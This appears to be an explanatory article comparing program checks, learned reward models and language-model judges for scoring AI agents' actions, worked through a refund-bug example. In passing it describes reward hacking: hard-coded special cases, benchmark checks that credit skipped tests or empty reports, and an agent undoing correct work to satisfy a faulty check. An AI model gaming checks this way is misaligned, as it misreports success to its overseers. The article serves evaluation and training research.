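# Combining program checks, learned reward models and model judgement to score an AI agent's actions

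## What is being scored, and by what

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It takes an action, such as opening a file, running a command or clicking on a page, then uses the result to choose its next action. People who build agents need a number, or at least a yes or no, for how well an action or a whole attempt went. Anything that returns such a verdict is a *scorer*. Developers mostly use three kinds: a program that tests the work, a model trained on examples of good and bad work, and a language model that follows written instructions to judge the work. They make different kinds of errors, which is the main reason for combining them.

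Suppose an online shop has a faulty refund function. A customer buys a jacket for $100 and a scarf for $20, uses a coupon for $12 off the order, and later sends back the jacket. The shop should refund $90, because the jacket's proportional share of the coupon is $10, but the function refunds $100. A developer gives the bug report to a coding agent, which reads the file with the refund function and another that records discounts, edits one line, runs the project's tests and submits the change.

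Each of these moves is an *action*. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of actions and what each one returned, such as file contents, test output or error messages. The *final result* is the state the agent leaves the code in. Either the trajectory or the result can be good when the other is bad. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. That message is part of the trajectory, while the result is whether the database holds a reservation. In the shop, the agent might repair the function perfectly but test it by sending real money to a real customer. A scorer that looks only at the finished code would give that attempt full marks.

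### The scorers and what they need

A *program check* is code that tests an action or its effects against a stated condition. It needs access to the state of the environment. For the refund function, it must be able to run the submitted code on the jacket order and compare the output with 90. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from public Python projects, uses program checks. According to Anthropic, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. For an agent that shops on a website, the check may be a database query confirming that the order exists.

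A *learned reward model* needs labelled or ranked examples. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual recipe. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model gives each response a number R, and training rests on the assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, that

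P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

If two patches to the refund function score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one is 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2 does not by itself mean "correct", and anyone who wants a pass/fail verdict has to pick a threshold. Training raises the predicted probabilities of the choices that annotators made.

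The examples used to train a reward model can come from another model instead of people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a helpfulness reward model trained this way. The developers had an earlier language model compare each pair of answers four times, averaged the results and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. The resulting reward model can inherit the earlier model's preferences.

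A *judge* is a language model with a written instruction, such as "the refund must equal the price paid, and the change must leave unrelated code alone". It needs no labelled examples of its own. The instruction is often a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria that the judge marks one by one. Judges differ in what they can see, and this matters a good deal. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. One judge reads the trajectory but never opens the agent's files, another reads text extracted from the changed files, and the paper's own judge, Gandalf, works inside the agent's environment with a terminal and read-only access to what the agent produced. A judge like Gandalf overlaps with a program check because it can run code, but the model interprets the output and decides the verdict, whereas in a program check the code decides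 it.

It also matters who wrote the check. A project's existing tests reflect its conventions and its developers' intent, as *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out, whereas a *self-written check*, one written by the acting agent or another model, may rest on a wrong expectation and misdirect the repair. Suppose the agent assumes that the shop splits a coupon evenly between items, so it takes $6 off the jacket, writes a function that returns $94, and adds a test that checks for $94. The test runs correctly and passes, but the customer gets $4 too much because the code and the test share the same wrong assumption. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues more generally that self-validation cannot reliably close the gap between what people wanted from software and how it behaves in use, and that a release needs independent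 evidence.

An outside judge is a different model from the one that acted. In *self-judgement*, the same model acts and judges, and this still counts as self-judgement if the model starts afresh with another prompt. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an extreme case, a translation system called SSR-Zero in which one model alternates between translating and grading, and the grades serve as its training rewards.

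### What developers do with a score

In the simplest use of a score, the agent attempts the task K times and the developer keeps the attempt with the highest score. If the agent repairs the refund function in half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four is correct is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A perfect scorer would therefore select a correct repair about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick, and a real scorer usually falls somewhere between. Selection can also produce training data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes how DeepSeek had an intermediate model generate candidates and used the best ones for further training.

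A score can also stop an action before it takes effect. There is no final result to test yet, so the scorer has to work from the proposed command and whatever came before it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that does this in the company's coding tool. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might mislead it into a bad decision. A quick yes-or-no pass errs on the side of blocking, and only the commands it flags go to a slower pass with written reasoning. The judge is meant to catch commands like the live refund to a real customer.

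How good such a judge must be depends on the alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their routine permission prompts. The testers refused it in 143 cases, while the judge blocked 937 of the same commands. The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the set-up alone.

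The third use is training by *reinforcement learning*. The model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts the same task several times. Each attempt is a *rollout*, and a scorer gives each rollout a number, the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make what it did in the higher-scoring rollouts more probable and what it did in the lower-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy makes new attempts and the loop repeats, without anyone having to show it a correct refund function.

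"Better" needs a point of comparison. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, in which the other rollouts for the same task supply the comparison. The *advantage* of rollout i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

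If four attempts at the refund function score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first attempt had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25, the standard deviation 0.43, and the advantages +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. In the basic version, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a pointless file read in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug. The method also clips the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

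If all four attempts score 1, each score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward. The same happens if all four score 0. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, which is why *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) includes a tiny constant in the formula's denominator. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group with equal scores contributes nothing, however many of its rollouts were wrong. A pass-or-fail check therefore provides no training signal on tasks that the policy always solves or never solves, which is one reason to add a scorer with finer gradations.

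Normalizing finer-grained scores can amplify noise. If a reward model gives the four attempts 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of one hundredth, which may be noise, into a full-sized update. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division, so small differences stay small.

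### Error rates and calibration

Suppose the agent produces 100 patches for the refund function and careful human review finds 40 of them right. The project's tests give these verdicts:

| | Right patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accept | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Tests reject | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A *false positive* is a wrong patch that the scorer accepts. The scorer accepts 12 of the 60 wrong patches, a false positive rate of 20%. A *false negative* is a right patch that the scorer rejects. It rejects 4 of the 40 right patches, a false negative rate of 10%. *Precision* is the share of accepted patches that are right, here 36 of 48, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of right patches that the scorer accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%.

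Precision depends on the agent as well as on the scorer. If a weaker agent produces only 10 right patches in 100 and the tests' error rates stay the same, the tests accept 9 right patches and 18 wrong ones, and precision drops to 33%.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, can mislead even more. In a study by Dücker and colleagues, investment bankers checked agents' spreadsheets and presentations against 2,464 rubric criteria and found that 66.3% of the criteria were met. A judge that always answers "met" would therefore be 66.3% accurate while detecting no failures. The human verdicts are also open to dispute, since two bankers working independently agreed on 92.1% of the criteria and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

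Scorers that accept more right answers often accept more wrong ones too. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several scorers on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose solutions are hard to check by rule. A strict matching program accepted only 10.1% of the right answers and 0.3% of the wrong ones. A learned reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of the right answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones; with a high threshold, it accepted 62.4% and 18.1%. Rule-based checks don't have to miss as many right answers as the strict program did, though. Another matching program accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

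The labels "positive" and "negative" depend on what a scorer is designed to detect. Anthropic calls an alarm a positive, so a false negative is a dangerous command that gets through. The labels for the patches follow the opposite convention, under which the same error is a false positive. In Anthropic's tests, the judge let through 17% of 52 real commands that had overstepped what the user authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones.

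Some scorers give a probability of success instead of a verdict. They can be tested for *calibration*, the agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency of success. A judge that gives each of 20 patches an 80% chance is well calibrated on those patches if 16 turn out right, and badly overconfident if 7 do. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured the calibration of models judging their own work on 100 hard programming tasks. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed patches written by the same model, it estimated a 73% chance of success on average, while the true rate was 35%.

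A judge can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell right patches from wrong ones. If it answered "35%" for every patch in that experiment, it would match the overall success rate but be useless for choosing among them. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the model's estimates to fit the observed outcomes, the average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But a right patch outranked a wrong one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and rescaling that preserves the order of the patches cannot raise that figure.

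Whether poor ranking or overconfidence does more harm depends on how the scores are used. Adding the same amount to every score in a group changes neither the best of K nor the group-relative advantage, so only poor ranking matters for those uses, not uniform overconfidence. Both do harm when a scorer uses a fixed threshold to stop actions.

### How the three scorers came into use

Learned reward models were the first of the three to become standard in training language models. Ackermann and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from human feedback to work from 2017 and 2020. The method was appealing because people could pick the better of two answers even when nobody could write a rule for choosing it.

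Rewards from automated checks came next, mainly for mathematics and code; *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites examples from as early as 2022. GRPO began in early 2024 with a learned reward model. A year later, DeepSeek kept GRPO for the first version of its reasoning model but rewarded only correct final answers, programs that passed predefined test cases, and proper formatting. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The developers had ruled out learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the score's designers wanted. *DeepSeek-R1* still used reward models for general requests, which have no test cases, but applied preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of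 training.

*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) notes in its account of the field that rules cover only what a program can verify and reject some correct answers. By 2023, researchers were already using language models as judges, both for evaluation and for training. In RLAIF, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes, a language model either labels the preferences that train a reward model or supplies the training rewards directly. In 2025, researchers began using rubrics as rewards, replacing the pass-or-fail check with a judge's marks on separate criteria. In the scheme that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each prompt has its own weighted criteria, and the weights may be negative for things to avoid. The judge marks whether each criterion holds, and a formula turns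 the marks into a reward between 0 and 1. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

As agents' tasks have grown, their scoring has also moved beyond program checks. The banking assignments that Dücker and colleagues studied take a human banker five hours on average and come with rubrics of 67 to 128 criteria, many of which no unit test could check. Some training still uses program checks, however. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what an agent's environment will return. Where a program check exists, it gives a judge's rubric score nine times the weight of the check, which it keeps to guard against reward hacking.

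## The case for program checks, including those an agent writes itself

Developers who favour program checks hold that code should be used to score an action whenever it can check the outcome directly. For example, one line of code can check whether the refund function returns 90 for the jacket order. That check gives the same result for the same function every time and takes very little compute to rerun. The agent's account of its own work, such as a closing message that says "I have carefully verified all refund cases", might sway a judge but can't change the number that the function returns.

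An agent can't raise its score on a program check through wording alone, which matters most in training, where each update reinforces whatever raised the score. DeepSeek used rules for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, which, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, gets easier as training goes on if a model assigns the reward. The developers still hoped for a robust reward model in future, though they acknowledged that for some tasks a reliable one is inherently hard to build. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* similarly explains that DeepSeek trained with rules first to build up fragile reasoning skills safely, and that preference rewards became feasible only once those skills were solid.

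### Reading the state instead of the screen

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) directly compared program checks with a model judge. It includes 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office tools and creative software, for agents that look at screenshots and operate the programs. For each application, a coding agent wrote a program that inspects the application's state by the most reliable route, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved file. A task has about seven checks on average, and the reward is the share that pass. This partial credit helps when every attempt in a group fails to complete the task. GPT-5.4, the best agent in the study, passed 88.4% of the checks on an average task but fully completed 68.3% of the tasks.

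People then marked 120 finished attempts, and Wei and colleagues scored the same attempts with the checks and with a judge, using one checklist for both. The checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. The gap is wider for whole tasks because one wrong mark among seven can reverse the verdict.

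The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could also retrieve more screenshots. Many mistakes hardly show in a screenshot. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones, format the wrong selection, or edit a field in a half-hidden panel. A terminal window shows only part of a long log. Code that queries the application doesn't depend on what was visible on the screen.

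The result therefore partly reflects the difference in evidence, since the checks used the application's state and the judge used pictures of it. The comparison doesn't show how well a judge such as Gandalf, which opens the agent's files itself, would have done. The selection of tasks also favoured code, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with criteria that code could not fully verify. For example, it may be hard to check with code whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes.

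The checks were less accurate at first. To find errors in them, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checks' verdicts with those of a language model that inspected the same runs. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The check was wrong in 76 of these, and an automatic procedure repaired 68. On the 120 tasks that people had marked, the repairs raised the checks' agreement with the human verdicts from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge agreed with the human verdicts on 95 of the 120, or 79%, so repairing errors that a model had helped to find widened the checks' lead from about six points to fifteen.

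### Tests that reject right answers

Many tests used to score coding agents were written for another purpose. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests come from the change that originally fixed each bug. Developers wrote them to confirm that particular fix, not to define what every acceptable fix must do.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they enforced a detail of the implementation. For example, one bug report is about making a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions, so a correct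 fix that uses another name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one problem describes a single bug in a function that finds modular roots, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the original change fixed.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing on them. That is 82 flawed problems, so if the reviewers were right, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are defective.

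Narrow tests also favour a model that saw the original fix in training, because it can supply an arbitrary name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes.

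OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents working under a researcher confirmed 200 of them, and a separate review with five engineers per task confirmed 249. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI has a stake in these findings, since its models look better if the tests are to blame for their failures. But it also reported flaws that had inflated its models' scores, which makes the audits more credible.

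In training, a false rejection loses a good example and also trains the agent against it. Suppose two of four attempts at the refund function are right, but a narrow test rejects one because the agent chose an unexpected name. GRPO gives the rejected attempt the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones, so the update makes a correct repair less probable.

As a remedy, OpenAI proposes that experienced developers write new tasks and tests specifically for evaluating models. It also notes that flawed tests are now much easier to find with the help of models.

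### Tests that accept wrong answers

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, examined the opposite error by *fuzzing*, or running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote faulty checks for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short Python programs, and paired each with a stricter version. The faulty checks accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray planted the bugs, so these rates don't show how common such bugs are in practice.

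Each repair to a faulty check reduced the number of wrong answers it accepted. A check that only confirmed that the required fields were present accepted 437 of 500 wrong tool calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and checking the argument values reduced it to 187. To reach zero, the check also had to forbid extra fields, duplicate fields and any text around the call. Another check, for programs, treated printed text as evidence of a correct result and accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. For example, a refund function that prints "90" but returns 100 could pass it. Requiring the right return value reduced the number accepted to 26, and adding tests beyond the visible ones reduced it to zero.

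Bugs of this kind are also easy to find by trial and error. In 98 of 100 trials, a search whose only feedback was the reward found a wrong tool call that scored as right within two tries. But the search drew on a fixed pool of templates, and Ray trained no language model, so the figure does not predict how quickly a policy would discover a bug.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 267 tasks from published agent benchmarks and had to discard 45 because the benchmarks' own checks were defective. In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at the command line, the code that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passed. In SWE-bench, an empty test report could earn full credit, so an agent could pass without changing anything.

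Ray recommends fuzzing a check before training starts. The developer collects the answers that a permissive version of the check accepts but a strict version rejects, examines them, adds the missing conditions and repeats the test with new variations. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of search and repair. It made checks much harder to exploit, while agents' success rates on legitimate attempts stayed about the same.

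A low false positive rate alone does not show that a repair worked. An existing validator rejected all 80 wrong tool calls that Ray tried, but only because it failed to parse any of them, so it would have rejected correct calls in the same format too. Ray therefore advises developers to report how many answers a check accepts and how many it can parse, along with its false positives.

### Checks that an agent writes itself

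Most tasks come without a program check, so someone has to write one. An obvious solution is to let a model do it. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two early examples. CodeT (2022) used model-written tests in code generation, and in Eureka (2023) a language model wrote reward functions as code.

The model first reads the task and works out what a correct outcome would look like. It then writes code that tests for that outcome and runs the code on the result of the action. The pass or fail becomes the action's score. The agent can use the score to decide whether to revise its work, and a developer can use it as a training reward. The code applies its test exactly, but nothing in the procedure verifies the model's understanding of the task, so the code may test for the wrong outcome.

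Suppose the shop wants a function that allows returns within 30 days of delivery, and the agent counts the 30 days from the order date. A customer orders a jacket on 1 March, receives it on 5 March and sends it back on 2 April. That is 28 days after delivery, so the shop owes a refund, but it is 32 days after the order, so the agent's function refuses. The agent then writes this test:

`assert refund_allowed(ordered="1 March", delivered="5 March", returned="2 April") == False`

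The test passes, as the test for $94 did in the coupon example. This is the circularity problem of self-written checks, and more tests based on the same reading would not expose it. If the agent made four attempts and only one counted from delivery, this test would reject the correct attempt and accept the other three, so choosing by the test would be worse than choosing at random.

The order of work affects how often this happens. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that existing code can strongly influence a check even when an agent is told to treat the written specification as the standard. They gave four coding agents a specification and an implementation that might or might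 not satisfy it. A set of checks counted as faithful if it rejected a wrong implementation and accepted every correct one. No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. When the implementation they were shown violated the specification, each agent's rate fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, because its checks accepted the violation or rejected the correct version.

Writing the test without looking at the code prevents this sort of copying, but not a second misreading of the same ambiguous sentence. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) proposes generating code and tests independently and keeping what agrees. This could help because 28% of the 100 invalid tests examined in the paper required behaviour that wasn't in the specification, and a correct program written separately would probably fail such a test. However, if the code and the tests are based on the same misreading,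 they will agree and the error will remain.

In the return example, the check accepts a wrong action, but self-written checks more often fail by rejecting right ones. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write checks from the task and its environment, without a solution to copy. The checks rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the right ones. GPT-6 Astra's checks had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepting 67.4% of right ones. For the nine models whose records Yin and colleagues analysed more closely, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task.

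One of these checks concerned a bank customer who wanted a credit card. The agent left a harmless query of the customer's dispute history off its list of permitted operations, so its check rejected all nine correct solutions, which used that query. The agent's own trial solution did not use the query, and the trial never finished because the agent had used up its allowed runs. Yin and colleagues studied 16 faulty checks in this detail. Half had passed self-tests that happened to avoid the faulty condition, and the other half had never accepted any solution before the agent submitted them. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split is not an estimate of how often each pattern occurs.

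Yin and colleagues suggest that an agent should trace each condition in its check to something in the task, then change a detail that the task leaves open and see whether the check still passes. For the return rule, the agent would look for words in the task that justify counting from the order date and find none. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it.

A check that rejects everything mostly wastes training, because equal scores provide no signal. A check that accepts one correct approach but rejects another is more harmful, because it trains the policy to avoid a legitimate solution.

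### Reusing a generated check

Writing a check is more worthwhile if it can score many attempts. But the requirement may change while the instruction stays the same. For example, "Assign this to Elena" means something different once another user has that name. Ning and colleagues tested whether generated checks still worked after such changes in web services for issue tracking, messaging, file storage and calendars. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, wrote 96 checks each. They were told that if a requirement depended on the service's data, the check should read it from the state before the agent started work.

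On the original data, 89 of the Flash checks and 83 of the Pro checks judged every outcome correctly. After the data changed, and with an added test in which an old solution no longer met the requirement, 82 and 79 did. Checks written afresh for the new data scored 82 and 86, so on this measure reusing the old checks made no difference for Flash and was slightly worse for Pro. One faulty check was for an instruction to assign a garden plot to a new person and keep its initial status. The plot was "Active" when Pro wrote the check, and Pro hard-coded that value. When the plot later began as "Dormant", the check rejected the correct result and accepted one that had wrongly changed the status to "Active".

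Ning and colleagues also compared the checks with a judge that, unlike the one in *OpenComputer*, could query the same data as the checks. The table gives Flash's results on tasks about collections, such as all files of a certain kind, together with running times from a separate sample.

| | Generated check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcomes accepted | 3.5% | 31.7% |
| Right outcomes accepted | 77.8% | 98.6% |
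| Median time per assessment | 0.58 seconds | 20.69 seconds |

The checks were far better at catching errors in collections, but the judge was far better at recognising correct work. On a sample of ordinary endings to agents' runs, the judge did better overall, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which it accepted right outcomes and rejected wrong ones) of 99.0%, compared with 92.1% for the checks. The checks were still much faster, and a check typically recovered the cost of writing it after twelve assessments with Flash and ten with Pro.

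In a second experiment, the system delivered an agent's work if a check passed it. Otherwise the agent learned only that the work had not been accepted, and it could continue up to twice. Ning and colleagues used 44 pairings of a check with an agent's run, and started each from two points in the run. In 33 pairings the check had made no errors on test outcomes for the same data, and 32 of these produced a correct delivery from both points, compared with only one of the other 11.

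Faulty checks sometimes damaged good work. In one run, the agent had assigned issues to the right team, but the check rejected the result. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the check accepted the incorrect result. Across the experiment, checks withheld 17 results, of which 13 were correct.

A message telling the agent to finish the request and preserve what it had done worked better than a check. Starting partway through the task, the Flash agent made 20 correct deliveries out of 22 with this message, and the Pro agent made 22. With the generated checks, they made 17 and 16. The checks might have helped more if the agent had known which condition failed, but a faulty check would then have given it more specific reasons to undo correct work.

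## The case for reward models learned from data

Many tasks have no test suite, and writing a good one takes a lot of work. Where tests exist, they usually return only pass or fail. Developers who favour learned reward models argue that a model trained on enough labelled attempts avoids both limits. It can score a new attempt without running any code, and it can give different scores to two attempts that both pass or both fail.

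Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the refund function. The first corrects how the function splits the coupon. The second adds a special case that returns 90 for the jacket order in the test and leaves other orders wrong. The third changes the right line but introduces a rounding error, and the fourth edits an unrelated file. The test gives the first two attempts a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0. A reward model that reads the code and the steps leading to it could rank all four. The ranking would help most when every attempt in a group gets the same test result.

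### Training on pairs and training on labels

One way to train a reward model uses pairs of responses and the Bradley-Terry probability given earlier. For a pair in which the annotator preferred a to b, training reduces the loss

loss = −ln P(a preferred to b) = ln(1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

If the reward model gives a score of 1 to the patch the annotator preferred and 2 to the other, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

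The other way is classification, which needs a label for each attempt on its own. The model reads the attempt and predicts a single word, YES if the attempt succeeded and NO if it failed. Its score is

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The training loss for this attempt is −ln 0.60 = 0.51 if it succeeded and −ln 0.20 = 1.61 if it failed.

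Unlike a pairwise score, a classification score can serve as an estimated probability of success, so developers can test its calibration. But the training labels are only yes or no, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the agent did three-quarters of the work. If two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.6, the first looks more like the successful attempts in the training data. That may well be because it is the better patch, but the labels don't rank passing patches against each other.

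### A reward model for coding agents

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used classification to build a reward model for agents that repair software. They had three language models make more than 400,000 attempts at repair tasks from four public collections. About 100,000 attempts, from roughly 170 code projects, were usable. They labelled an attempt YES, meaning resolved, if it passed the tests that had failed before the original fix and passed after it. The reward model, SWE-RM, reads the whole trajectory and the final patch. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, which reduces the compute needed to run it.

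The amount of training data affected both average accuracy and how selection changed as candidates were added. With fewer than 5,000 examples, selection could get worse with more candidates, because each one is another chance for a wrong attempt to receive a mistakenly high score and be chosen. With more than 20,000 examples, selection generally improved as candidates were added, although the gains from more training data levelled off after about 25,000 examples.

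Length was another obstacle, because a coding agent's trajectory includes every file it opened and every line of test output. Most earlier reward models for this work could read up to 32,000 tokens. Shum and colleagues varied the limit and measured how many attempts the model could score and how often the highest-scoring of 32 attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeded.

| Maximum length (tokens) | Attempts scored | Success rate of selected attempt |
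|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The agent succeeds in 67.0% of single attempts, so selection with the shortest token limit was no better than a random pick. A model with a short limit can't select a long attempt even if it is the only correct one. The longest limit needs about twice the graphics memory of the 32,000-token limit.

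SWE-RM also raised the success rate of a smaller agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, from 51.6% to 62.0%. The best test-based selector in the comparison reached 54.6% for Flash and 67.6% for Max. That selector relied on tests written by a model, so the result supports using a learned reward model over model-written tests. It doesn't show that a reward model could replace a project's own tests, which determined whether each attempt counted as successful.

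### Why choosing well is not enough for training

Developers had commonly judged such reward models by how well they picked the best attempt. Shum and colleagues found this measure badly misleading for two small early versions, A and B. Choosing attempts with A raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 points, and choosing with B raised it by 4.5. But when they used the models as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

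For example, suppose two of four attempts are correct, and both reward models give the highest score to the same correct attempt. The GRPO formula gives the advantages.

| Attempt | Score from A | Advantage with A | Score from B | Advantage with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +0.93 |
| Right | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.2 | −1.67 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.7 | +0.19 |

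A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring attempt gets a right answer with either model. But training uses every score, so B reinforces both wrong attempts, and its largest update makes a right attempt less likely.

*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, reflects this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. In the example, A scores the right attempt higher in all four right-wrong pairs, for an AUC of 1, while B does so in only two, for an AUC of 0.5. The AUCs of the real models differed by 0.095.

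A also had a lower *expected calibration error* (ECE), about a third of B's. To calculate ECE, a developer sorts the attempts into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of attempts. Suppose ten attempts have an average score of 0.9 and six succeed, while another ten have an average score of 0.2 and one succeeds. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.2.

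A reward model can select attempts well even when its probability estimates are badly calibrated. When Shum and colleagues changed the ratio of successful to failed training examples from 2:1 to 1:8, the expected calibration error (ECE) on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max rose from 0.121 to 0.541, but the success rate of the selected attempts fell only from 71.0% to 70.6%. The error probably rose because a model trained mostly on failures underestimates the chance of success for an agent that usually succeeds. Calibration can also improve without better ranking, as it did when Kaddour and colleagues rescaled a model's estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), much of the drop in an agent's calibration error came from learning how rarely its steps led to success.

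Shum and colleagues give a mathematical reason to care about calibration. If 70% of the attempts that score 0.7 are right, and likewise for every other score, using the score as the reward produces the same average update as using the true verdict. This argument applies to raw scores, but they rescale scores within each group of attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. Rescaling cancels any error that shifts or scales every score alike. Calibration errors still do harm if they vary between attempts in the same group, or if a developer adds the score to a number with a fixed scale, such as a test result.

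AUC can be misleading when it is calculated over many tasks together, as Shum and colleagues did with 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks. A reward model could do well on that measure by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks, even if it could not distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same task, which is the only comparison that matters within a group. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports three reward models for coding agents with the same AUC of 0.62 on SWE-bench attempts. When each was used to pick the best of eight attempts on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, the success rates were 45.6%, 63.6% and 73.8%, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. Calculating AUC separately for each task and then averaging would be a better test of a training reward.

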